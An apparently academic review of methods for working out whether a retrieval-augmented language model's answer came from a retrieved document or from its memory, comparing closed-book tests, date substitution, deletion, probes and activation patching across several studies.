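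Suppression varies with the model and the prompt, though. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a capital city, then asked a question about it. In some tests they put an unrelated passage about plant cells between the two. About 128 tokens of this filler raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some newer models the filler lowered that rate, by up to 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in the Ministral-3 family. The wording of the question mattered even more. For Qwen3-14B, switching between a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. A closed-book result for one wording may therefore be weak evidence about a run that uses another wording and also includes a document.

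*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) gives some evidence of a mechanism inside the model. It tested models that accept both text and images on documents that contradicted their memory. When text named a person or place, attention to the document in early layers suppressed the later layers that would otherwise have recalled facts about that person or place. The suppression was much weaker when the model recognised the subject from an image. This resembles the equation R = M and not C, but the experiments don't show whether a document that agrees with memory would also switch recall off.

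*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites a different account from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that facts from memory and facts from the document travel through largely separate circuits and coexist, without one directly suppressing the other. If that is right, a fact could reach the late layers from both sources in a redundant run. The closed-book inference would then be wrong for a different reason, because memory would have been active but would not have been the only source.

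### What a closed-book failure shows

Conversely, we might infer that if the model fails without the document, the document must have produced its answer. This inference is much safer in Abbas and colleagues' data. The model followed the edited passages on 199 (97%) of the 205 claims it couldn't produce closed-book. But it followed them on 92% of all claims, so much of our confidence in the inference doesn't depend on the closed-book check.

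On the other six claims, the model still gave the original value, although the passages no longer contained it and the model hadn't produced it closed-book. The model may have worked the value out from other details in the passages, or the passages may have triggered recall of something that the question alone did not.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that a closed-book test can miss a fact stored in a model's weights, because the form of the request can determine whether the model retrieves it. A model learned facts from declarative sentences and could complete such sentences 99.7% of the time, but its accuracy was zero when the request took the form of a list. Rewriting the request to end in "is" raised accuracy to 94.8%. In another test, the experimenters kept the list form but replaced a single internal state, computed from the wording of the request,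 with the corresponding state from the declarative form. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size had no effect, and the reverse swap reduced accuracy on the declarative form to 2.3%.

A document can also change the form of a request. Suppose a model fails on a bare question about where a treaty was signed but could complete the sentence "The treaty was signed in". If a retrieved passage contains those words followed by the city, the model might recall the city as well as read it. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* found signs that late attention to the document sometimes supports the remembered answer. The paper hypothesizes a related explanation, that the model may recall facts about a person or place while processing the passage that mentions it.

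Astaraki and colleagues' results also suggest that a closed-book failure doesn't rule memory out. For each model, they looked only at questions it had failed without documents. When the search loop never found a passage for at least one step of the reasoning, the models still answered 49% of these questions correctly, compared with 78% when every step was covered. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses or come from other passages that happened to contain the answer. But the paper suggests the models least affected by missing passages were drawing on strong knowledge of their own, which would mean the closed-book test had missed some of it.

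Sampling the model's answers adds further errors. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a single closed-book run will miss the fact 70% of the time, and three independent runs will all miss it 34% of the time. Refusals, like those of Gemini 1.5 Pro described earlier, are also weak evidence.

### Sorting test items

Closed-book runs are useful for choosing and interpreting test questions. Fouilhé and colleagues needed them to check whether models followed a false statement simply because they had no competing memory. When the prompt named a false author for a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true one. However, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name a single author correctly even without the false statement, so their answers weren't evidence of how they choose between two sources. For capitals and official languages, models above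 about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the facts, so following the false statement did reflect a choice.

AttriWiki, the dataset from *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, uses closed-book runs to build examples with only one available source. For each name selected from a Wikipedia passage, the model is asked to supply the name with three different prompts and no passage. If any prompt produces the name or a close equivalent, the name counts as known, and another model removes every mention of it from the passage so that only memory can supply it. If all three prompts fail, the name stays in the passage, and presumably only the document can supply it. About half of the names counted as known for each of the three models tested, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper then trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using the models' internal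 activity.

Counting a single correct answer as knowledge is sensible here. If the test wrongly marked a name as unknown, the name would stay in the passage even though the model remembered it, and the data would include a redundant case labeled "document". If a lucky guess marked a name as known, the name would be removed from the passage and the model would usually just fail to produce it. Sun and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which suited their different aim of teaching models when to decline. The paper on AttriWiki calls its test an "operational proxy" for memory, since three failures don't prove that a fact is absent.

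Sorting questions this way also tends to separate them by subject, because models remember facts about some things more than others. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages could partly tell the two groups apart, scoring between 0.65 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. Passages in the "document" group more often contained phrases such as "born in", while those in the "memory" group used broader terms such as "countries". Anyone who sorts questions this way has to check that later differences between the groups come from the source of the answer and not from the subject matter.

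The closed-book run should also take place in a separate conversation. Otherwise, in a redundant case, the model's earlier reply is in the prompt and becomes a third possible source for its next answer, alongside the document and its memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, but only 85.1% when it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. The later message also announced that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not account for the whole drop.

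A closed-book success in a separate conversation shows that memory was an available source for an answer given in deployment. If the document also states the answer, the case is redundant, and the closed-book test doesn't show which source the model used. AttriWiki's sorting aims to exclude such cases, so a classifier that does well on its examples may still fail on answers like "Paris".

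## What do edits to the document show when memory agrees with it?

With the document deleted, the model still answers "Paris" from memory. Value substitution, such as changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the document, makes the document and memory disagree, so the model's next answer shows which one it follows.

This table lists five ways in which a model could reach "Paris" when the document names Paris and the model also remembers it.

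| What the model does | Document deleted | Document changed to "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the document, which switches recall off | Paris | Lyon |
| Reads and recalls, and the document wins disagreements | Paris | Lyon |
| Recalls, then checks the document and adopts its value if they differ | Paris | Lyon |
| Reads and recalls, and memory wins disagreements | Paris | Paris |
| Recalls and ignores the document | Paris | Paris |

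Deletion gives the same result in every row. Substitution is more informative because it distinguishes models that give the document's answer from models that give the remembered one. But it can't distinguish a model that reads the answer in the document from one that recalls it and only checks it against the document.

### Copies inside the document

Long documents often repeat facts, so a model may have a backup in the document as well as in memory. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a report on an election in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in the past. The figure appears in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34. If a researcher covers only the first chart, the model can still answer.

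To measure this effect, the experiment gave four models six pages at a time, including at least one copy of the required fact, and covered parts of the text with gray boxes. When only the officially marked location was covered, the models still gave 76% to 94% of their correct answers. When every known copy was covered, they gave 20% to 53%. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, the standard test would make the marked location look unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact appearing somewhere on the pages. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), but random boxes of the same size changed far fewer answers.

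Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that people often confuse: whether the answer needs one particular region, whether it needs the fact at all, and which region the model read. Covering one copy of the fact tests the first, and covering every copy tests the second. No combination of covered regions tests the third. The same is true when the second copy is in the model's weights, except that the experimenter can't cover that copy.

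### Replacing a date throughout the passages

Abbas and colleagues avoid the problem of copies by changing all of them at once. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question with five retrieved passages in the prompt, and cites them. It always picks the most likely token.
2. A program looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It drops the case if the number is also in the question, where the model could read it whatever the passages said.
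3. The program replaces the number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers the question again, using the edited passages.
5. If the model gives the false number, the program labels the claim "document". If it gives the original number, the label is "memory". The program discards answers that assert neither.

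Each model answered 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, and 542 to 613 of the answers contained a number that the program could edit. The program then discarded 19% to 24% of these cases because the model gave neither the original number nor the edited one. If the discarded cases differ from the rest, the rates below are biased. The method also cannot test answers without numbers, such as "Paris".

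| Model | Claims with a label | Labelled "memory" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

The number before the "B" in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Within the Qwen family the share rises with size, as expected if larger models remember more and rely on their memory more. But Llama-3.1-8B has a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so size is not the only factor. All six models are small by current standards, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues in the leading models.

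These shares describe conflict runs, not how many of the original answers came from memory.

The first version of the experiment gave much higher figures because it left the passage titles unedited. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" was edited to give the year as 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title, and the program would label that answer "memory". People who labeled a sample of the answers without seeing the program's labels disagreed with it in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Between 31% and 95% of the original "memory" cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, still had the true value in a title or in the question. After the correction, the share of answers labeled "memory" fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

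The experimenters had overlooked the title, which was another redundant source. Even the corrected edit could leave other clues to the answer in the document. If a passage gives a person's birth year and her age when she won a prize, the model can still work out the year of the prize after the program has changed it everywhere it is stated. Any such clue would make memory look more important than it was.

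### Why deletion predicts these labels badly

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether deletion could predict their labels, reasoning that a claim probably came from memory if deleting a passage barely lowers the claim's probability. Leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time, scored an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 on the six models, where 0.5 is guessing. ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of text and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model they ran it on. The uncertainty range for that score is 0.413 to 0.605, so the result doesn't show that ContextCite is worse than leave-one-out.

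Their explanation is that deletion tests something different from substitution. Deleting a passage removes its support for every possible value at once, while substitution makes the model choose between two. When the evidence is redundant, the model can get the same value from the other passages or from memory, so deletion lowers the probability only a little, whichever source the model used. They state this as a belief and did not compare claims with one supporting passage to claims with several.

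Other experiments suggest that redundancy does weaken the effect of deletion. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on pages that contained copies of a fact, the marked passage got about a third of the score it got without copies, because ContextCite split the credit among them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested whether memory has the same effect. The researchers trained three models further on cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with passages from those documents and from others withheld from the training. After the extra training, scores fell for all three deletion methods that rely on the probability of the answer.

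The same paper tested whether any of four methods could tell passages the model had trained on from passages it hadn't. The best scored 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This isn't quite a test of provenance, because the labels recorded only whether the model had trained on a passage, and a model can still use a passage it saw in training.

Redundancy among the passages can't fully explain the low scores. Deleting all the passages at once removes that redundancy, but in Abbas and colleagues' experiment this test still scored only between 0.619 and 0.751, which is better than leave-one-out but not good. Measuring the effect only at the disputed number, instead of averaging over the whole sentence, raised the score to between 0.697 and 0.877, so part of the weakness came from including about a dozen words that had nothing to do with the date.

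Deleting the document shows whether the model can answer from memory, but the label records whether the model preferred its remembered answer to a false date. As the previous section described, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passages even when it knew the original value, so even a deletion test that measures memory well is a poor guide to the label.

### How far to move the date

The labels also depend on which false date the experimenter chooses.

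| False date | Distance from the original | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Default | 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Far | 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

On the same questions, the 7B model's share of "memory" labels is more than three times as high with far dates as with near ones. If we assume that a model that rejects a near date would also reject a far one, roughly 84% of the 7B model's claims follow the passages at every distance, 5% resist at every distance, and the other 12% or so change their label with the size of the edit.

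These figures show how often the earlier objection matters, that Lewis's influence theory needs a measure of how distant an alteration is. For 84% of the claims, the document influences the answer however wide a range of dates we consider. For the 12%, the extent of its influence depends on whether a date 150 years away counts as "not too distant", which the theory doesn't settle.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, had already found the same pattern in other models. They asked roughly 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates, and changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts. The further the document's value was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it.

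One of their examples shows why distance is hard to define. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. When the document listed 45 mg, the model answered 45. When the document listed 12 mg, it answered 20, although 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is. Perhaps 12 mg seemed too low for a maximum dose. The model's answer depends on how plausible the new value seems to it, and arithmetic distance is only a rough guide to plausibility.

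A model that rejects an absurd date is using good judgement. Abbas and colleagues recognise this, and describe their method as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence rather than provenance in general. They consider the near dates the closest approximation to provenance, but the share was still falling at those dates, so there is no sign that it had settled.

Other details of the edit matter too. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, tested ATLAS, a model trained together with its retriever. They asked it for the capital of Sweden with different one-sentence documents:

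| What the document claims | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden made Stockholm its capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Sweden made Milan its capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan has been a capital since 1634, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Swedes have known about Milan since 1634, with no mention of a capital | Milan | 0.98 |

A sentence that mentioned Sweden but not a capital still produced "Milan", but leaving out the word "Sweden" was enough to bring back "Stockholm". An experimenter who used only the second sentence would conclude that the document determines the answer, and one who used only the third would conclude that memory does.

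*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that two earlier studies got very different results because they edited passages differently. In one, which swapped a single name in a passage, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent new passages supporting the false answer, they followed the passage about 96% of the time. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage consistent with the original answer, which may reveal the edit. The paper infers this from the two studies and didn't test it directly.

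It did test the effect of instructions. When the prompt told five models to use only the document, they all followed a false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for DeepSeek V3. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the share of "memory" labels rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference, which makes sense because the program edits every copy.

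### When the model reports both dates

Qwen2.5-14B often gave answers that the two labels don't cover. These answers included the false date from the passages, the date from the model's memory, and a comment that the source seemed to be wrong. In one example, the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, and the answer repeated that date but added that it seemed "unusually high". There were 140 such answers, 25.7% of that model's records, compared with one from Qwen2.5-7B and five from Llama-3.1-8B.

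Abbas and colleagues count these answers as "document" because they assert the false date. On that count, the table gives the 14B model a memory share of 13.3%. The share would rise to 20.0% if these answers were left out and to 46.7% if they were counted as "memory". Three people also labelled 120 of this model's answers, and the majority disagreed with the program on 20. In 18 of those, the program had chosen "document" and the people "memory", mostly because the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

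It would be a mistake to force these answers into either category, since the model plainly had both dates available.

They also bear on whether documents suppress recall. In at least a quarter of its records, the 14B model recalled a date while a passage in the prompt gave a different one. That looks more like reading and recall happening in parallel than the document suppressing recall. However, the conflict itself may have prompted the recall, and the original run had no conflict.

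### From the edited run back to the original

Abbas and colleagues argue that their labels are constructed, so nobody has to infer what happened inside the model. The false date can only have come from the passages, and the original date can only have come from memory once the program has removed every copy of it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* objects that methods based on conflicts "conflate provenance with conflict resolution". These methods show which source the model followed when the two disagreed, but in the original run they agreed.

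The two positions are compatible if we distinguish the edited run from the original one. The labels are good evidence about the edited run, apart from leaks such as the titles. The objection is to using them to draw conclusions about the original run, which requires also assuming that the model chooses its source in the same way whether or not the sources agree.

One result suggests that this assumption is only partly true. The classifier trained on AttriWiki, where each example has only one available source, scored 0.91 to 0.92 on new examples of the same kind (1 is perfect), but 0.77 to 0.81 on examples in which a false statement contradicted the model's memory. It did well on two other sets of questions without conflicts, so unfamiliar material alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The model's internal activity seems to differ somewhat in conflict runs, although some of the drop could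 come from the new subjects or from wrong labels.

Two checks would make it safer to draw conclusions about the original document from the edited one. An experimenter could try several plausible false values for each claim and accept a label only if it stayed the same, whereas Abbas and colleagues used one value per claim at each distance. An experimenter could also show that parts of the document left unchanged by the edit determine which source the model uses. The Swedish example suggests this for ATLAS, since whether it copied "Milan" depended on whether the sentence mentioned Sweden, and swapping one city for another leaves that mention unchanged.

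Farahani and Johansson took the same step for redundant cases. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the document, replaced the answer in the document, and found that the model mostly copied the replacement. They concluded that it relies more on the document when both sources are available. This is a reasonable inference about a model trained to use retrieved text, but it assumes that the model also relied more on the document before the edit.

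If the assumption holds, the two labels support different conclusions. A claim that changes to match every plausible edit shows that the model read the document and that the document determined the answer, though memory may also have been active. If the claim stays the same after every edit, memory was active, but the model may have read the document too.

When a claim changes to match the edits, the model probably read it in the document. The main rival explanation is that the model recalled the answer and used the document only as a check. This is less plausible if the same model also follows the passages for facts it doesn't know, because it then has no recalled answer to check. The model would need one process for facts it knows and another for facts it doesn't. The simpler explanation is that it reads the answer in both cases, but substitution alone can't rule out the other.

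### When it pays to flag a citation

An operator who wants to warn readers that a cited claim probably came from memory can't tell from the citation. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims labelled "memory" had a citation, about the same share as for claims labelled "document".

A warning can go wrong in two ways. The system may miss a memory-driven claim, or it may flag a claim that did come from the document. Let a false flag cost 1 and a miss cost c. If a share p of the flags are right, each flag on average saves pc and wastes 1 − p, so the gain is

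pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if the precision p is above 1/(1 + c). More than half of the flags have to be right if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, but only more than a quarter if a miss is three times as bad.

The best precision that Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, so 55 of every 100 flags would be wrong. If each right flag gains the operator one unit and each wrong flag loses one, those 100 flags would lose 10 units. Under the same assumption, flagging gave no net gain for any of the six models on ASQA. The main obstacle is that memory-driven claims are rare. If they make up 8% of claims, the detector has to flag them at about 11 times the rate of other claims before half of its flags are right.

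The result changes if a miss counts as worse than a false flag. That weighting is reasonable, because a false flag only makes a reader check a sound citation, while a miss leaves her with a wrong idea of where the claim came from. When a miss counted three times as much, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for the 14B model, 7% for the 1.5B model and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and didn't help the other three models. The largest reduction was 46%, for the 14B model when a miss counted five times as much, and it required flagging 35% of the claims.

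Those figures are for a detector that examines only the number chosen in the experiment. A deployed system would have to check every number in the answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, checking every number lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668.

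## Can the model's internal activity show which source was used?

Editing the document changes the run that a researcher wants to explain. But anyone with access to the weights can record the model's internal activity during the original run, where the document named Paris and the model answered "Paris". If copying a word from the prompt and recalling it from the weights use different parts of the network, that recording might show which source the model used, which the answer alone can't show.

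A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. *Attention heads* are units in each layer that move information between tokens, while the layer's *MLP block* transforms each token's hidden state separately. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the source of an answer, from hidden states. In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces part of one run's activity with the same part from another run and checks whether the output changes.

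### A probe trained on one source at a time

Each example in AttriWiki, the dataset described earlier, leaves the model only one source for a name. The researchers recorded hidden states as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B produced each name, and trained probes to label the examples "contextual" or "parametric".

The probes' scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and counts both labels equally. Probes that saw only the final layer scored from about 0.84 to 0.90. Probes that combined all the layers scored from 0.91 to 0.96 and gave most of their weight to the middle layers. The highest scores came from the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored below 0.7, so most of this signal can't come from the wording.

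Without further training, the probes also correctly labelled 92% to almost 100% of the answers in two other sets of questions. But one set always included a paragraph with the answer and the other never included a paragraph, so a probe that only detected the presence of a paragraph would have done just as well. To check this, the researchers paired questions a model could already answer with random, irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still labelled 92% of those answers "parametric".

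*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* then tested questions that either the context or the model's memory could answer. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers "contextual". The paper takes this to mean that models overwhelmingly default to the context, and that the probe isn't merely detecting whether the weights hold the fact.

The second conclusion is sound. The models had already answered these questions without the paragraph, so a probe that detected stored facts would have labelled nearly all of them "parametric". The first conclusion is harder to support because the probe's training data included no redundant cases.

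| | Passage states the answer | Model can answer without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | yes | no | contextual |
| Training example | no | yes | parametric |
| Redundant case | yes | yes | 87.1% contextual |

In the probe's training data, the passage stated the answer exactly when the model didn't know it. In a redundant case, the passage states the answer and the model also knows it, so the probe has to extrapolate. It mostly labeled the passage as the source in these cases, which could mean that it detects copying, or only that it detects a passage containing the answer.

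In one control, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B paragraphs that contained the correct answer in an unrelated sentence. The correct label is presumably "parametric", since such a sentence doesn't answer the question. The probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54%, close to guessing. So the answer merely appearing in the prompt seems to push some labels toward "contextual". However, the researchers didn't check that every sentence was unrelated, and the model may sometimes have copied the answer even from an unrelated one.

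There is better evidence that the probe detects something about what the model did. When the model knew the fact and the paragraph was irrelevant, answers labelled "contextual" were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong. When only the paragraph had the answer, answers labelled "parametric" were about 30% more likely to be wrong. If the probe detected only what the prompt contained, we would not expect its labels to differ between right and wrong answers under the same conditions.

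The 87.1% is therefore fair evidence that the models read the passage in most redundant runs. It is much weaker evidence that they didn't also recall the answer, because the probe has no label for "both". Suppose reading raises a probe's score by 3 points, recall lowers it by 2, and any positive score means "contextual". The probe then labels every single-source example correctly. In a redundant run, the score is +1 if both processes run and +3 if the document has suppressed recall. The probe labels both cases "contextual", although the document was one of two causes in the first and the only cause in the second.

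The probe's scores would be more informative than its labels. If redundant runs scored like runs in which only the document had the answer, that would suggest the model did not recall the answer, while intermediate scores would suggest that both processes ran. But a low score might only mean that the material was unlike the probe's training data. On the conflict questions, where the true source is easier to identify, the AttriWiki probes did well on geography but scored between 0.37 and 0.63 on which company makes or owns a product, a kind of fact their training data hardly covered.

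### Comparing the model with and without the document

A probe can also use the change the document makes to the hidden states. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues ran nine models with and without a passage and took the difference between the hidden states at the last token. For each layer, they found the direction along which these differences varied most and projected each difference onto it. A classifier then used these projections to predict whether the model had seen the passage in training.

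The passages came from Wikipedia, and the researchers counted text from before March 2017 as seen and text from after February 2018 as new. The classifier, which used the models' internal activity, separated the two better than methods that used only the probability of the text. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the nine models, while the other methods scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

But the classifier predicts only whether the model trained on a passage, not whether it read the passage in this run. Even a new passage can resemble the training text closely enough to trigger recall. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". The classifier would help even less with "Paris", because almost any page that names the capital of France resembles something in the training data.

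In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested models whose exact training texts are known. On five Pythia models the AUROC was between 0.505 and 0.510, which is indistinguishable from guessing. On OLMo-2-7B it was 0.508, with an uncertainty range of 0.482 to 0.534. The OLMo test was large enough to detect an AUROC of 0.570 reliably, so it could have missed a weak signal but probably not one as strong as those in the May results. The two papers used different models, and the Pythia models are much smaller, so the October results don't refute the earlier ones. But they raise the possibility that the May classifier partly detected some other difference between old and new Wikipedia text.

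The October paper also compared the model's hidden states when the passage contradicted its memory with those when the passage agreed. On 112 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the difference predicted, with an AUROC of 0.960, which source the model followed. The distance along the main direction had an AUROC of 0.593.

The ranking reversed when the researchers tried to change the answers. Pushing the hidden states along the main direction switched 24 of 110 answers from the remembered value to the passage's, while pushes of the same size that did not follow that direction switched none. A signal that predicts the source well may therefore be useless for controlling it, and a signal that can control the source may predict it poorly.

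When the passage agreed with memory, the model still answered correctly 97.8% of the time after a push. Yu and colleagues count this as a success, since a good intervention shouldn't disturb other answers. But such interventions can't explain a redundant answer, because pushing the model toward either the document or memory gives "Paris". They state that replacing the passage with a conflicting one "does not identify the source of the original agreeing answer".

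### Components that copy and components that recall

A more direct approach is to find the parts of the network that do the copying. Farahani and Johansson did this in 2024 for ATLAS, using questions that the model could answer with or without the document. For the question "What is the capital of Iran?", one document named Tehran and an edited version named Rome. They measured the model's preference for the false answer as

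Y = log (probability of "Rome" / probability of "Tehran")

They then took one component's activity from the Rome run, inserted it into the Tehran run and measured how much Y rose. This rise is the component's *indirect effect*, the part of the document's influence that passes through that component.

Nearly all of the effect passed through the answer's tokens in the document, and mainly through MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. A second experiment added noise to the words for the country and the relation ("Iran" and "capital"). Those words mattered most in early layers, where the model seems to check whether the document is relevant before copying anything.

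This is value substitution inside the network. The Tehran run is a redundant case, and inserting "Rome" shifted the answer even though memory still supplied "Tehran". The tokens for "Tehran" in the document therefore influenced the answer, in Lewis's sense. As with edits to the text, the result can't rule out that the model recalls the answer and only checks it against the document.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* credits Kahardipraja and colleagues (2025) with locating the attention heads that retrieve from the document and those that retrieve from memory. Their method relies on cases where the document and memory conflict, so the paper's earlier objection to such methods applies to it.

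Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a single vector to switch models between copying and recall. They wrote 7,642 pairs of sentences, with both sentences in a pair containing the same false answer to a question. One question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica). The relevant sentence places the ridge in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the irrelevant and relevant sentences.

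When a document stated a false answer directly, the models almost never gave the true one. Adding 30 times the vector to the false answer's tokens in an early layer restored the true answer on up to 66% of questions for Gemma2-2B, 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 36% for OLMo-2-1B, all small open models. Getting a model to copy the document was easier, since it took only three times the vector, in the opposite direction, and worked at several positions in the prompt.

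The true answer was therefore still available in the two larger models in many runs where they copied a false one. The document may have switched recall off, since an intervention in an early layer could let recall start again. Recall may also have run alongside copying but had less effect on the answer. Both explanations concern cases where the document conflicts with the model's memory, and neither establishes whether recall is active when the document is right.

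### Steering is not the same as explaining

Changing a model's choice with a vector doesn't show that the model uses that vector when nobody interferes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying the authority of a false claim. Some prompts contained "The grass is definitely purple", and others called the same claim an unverified rumor. They used only prompts in which the claim agreed with the model's memory to find the direction in the hidden states that separated authoritative from doubtful claims.

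Adding this direction to the rumor prompts raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from the authoritative prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. But these interventions were three to four times as large as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, so they moved the model well beyond its normal behaviour.

A fairer test exchanges values that the model produces by itself. For each pair of prompts, Shih and colleagues swapped only the part of the hidden state along the authority direction, at eight layers. The reported effect was 68% of the natural gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. These figures add the effects of both swaps in each pair, so a complete exchange would score 200%. The average effect of one swap was therefore 34%, 28% and 15% of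 the gap. The authority direction affects the choice, but most of the choice depends on something else.

In another test, the direction detected authority with an AUROC of at least 0.995 when transferred from facts about US states to facts about countries, and the reverse. But changing it at any single layer shifted the models' choices by at most 4 percentage points, compared with natural gaps of 45 to 49 points.

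The same caution applies to the AttriWiki probe. Its score of 0.96 shows that the source can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model's answer depends on the feature the probe reads. Shih and colleagues' swap test would be the natural check, but it relies on a difference in behaviour, and in a redundant case the model answers "Paris" both before and after the swap.

### When one route covers for another

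Activation patching has the same problem as deleting the document, because two routes inside the network can each be enough to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two kinds. *Noising* takes a component's activity from a run that lacks the answer and inserts it into a run that has the answer, to test whether the component is necessary. *Denoising* does the reverse, to test whether the component is sufficient.

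For "Paris", the run that lacks the answer has to lack both sources. It could ask for the capital of Velmora, an invented country, with a document that names no capital. The results depend on how the two routes combine:

| Arrangement | Corrupt one route | Restore one route |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough (OR) | the answer survives | the answer returns |
| The answer needs both routes (AND) | the answer disappears | nothing happens |
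| The contributions add up (ADDER) | a partial loss | a partial gain |

In an OR arrangement, noising has the same weakness as removing one source at a time, so a researcher who used only noising would find neither route. Denoising finds both, because restoring either route in the Velmora run brings "Paris" back.

The AND case occurs in practice. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. Corrupting a single attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring single heads typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold before the model cites, including a match between the name in the question and the name in the document. The model can also decide to cite in parallel with answering, so knowing how a citation arose doesn't explain how the answer did.

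In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the asymmetry to find *circuits*, the sets of connections that produce a behaviour. They search once with noising and once with denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND arrangements, those that only denoising finds belong to OR arrangements, and those that both find are additive. If the two searches don't use matching thresholds, some additive connections are misclassified. In the circuits they examined, OR arrangements typically linked backup paths for the same function. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also recommends combining the two procedures.

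Chen and colleagues also point out that most existing methods use noising and look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Such a circuit needs only one connection from each OR arrangement, so the search discards the rest. A diagram of how a model produced "Paris" could show only copying heads even though recall was just as active. Recall would be missing because of the search method, and a different search might keep recall and discard copying.

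The choice of measure matters too. In the earlier example, reading adds 6 points to the internal score for "Paris" and recall adds 5, for a total of 11. The answer needs only 4, so either source is enough. Corrupting the reading route lowers the score to 5 without changing the answer, so a researcher who checks only the answer will miss the contribution of reading that shows up in the score.

Even the score can mislead, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate when one part is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda describe experiments on a sentence-completion task in which researchers disabled the attention heads that normally supply a name, and other heads took over supplying it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect and found, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, that this compensation made up about 70% of the loss.

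Suppose instead that the document switches recall off, so that reading adds 6 points and recall adds none. If a researcher blocks reading and recall makes up 70% of the loss, the score falls only to 4.2 and the model still answers "Paris". The 1.8-point drop greatly understates the contribution of reading, which supplied all 6 points in the original run.

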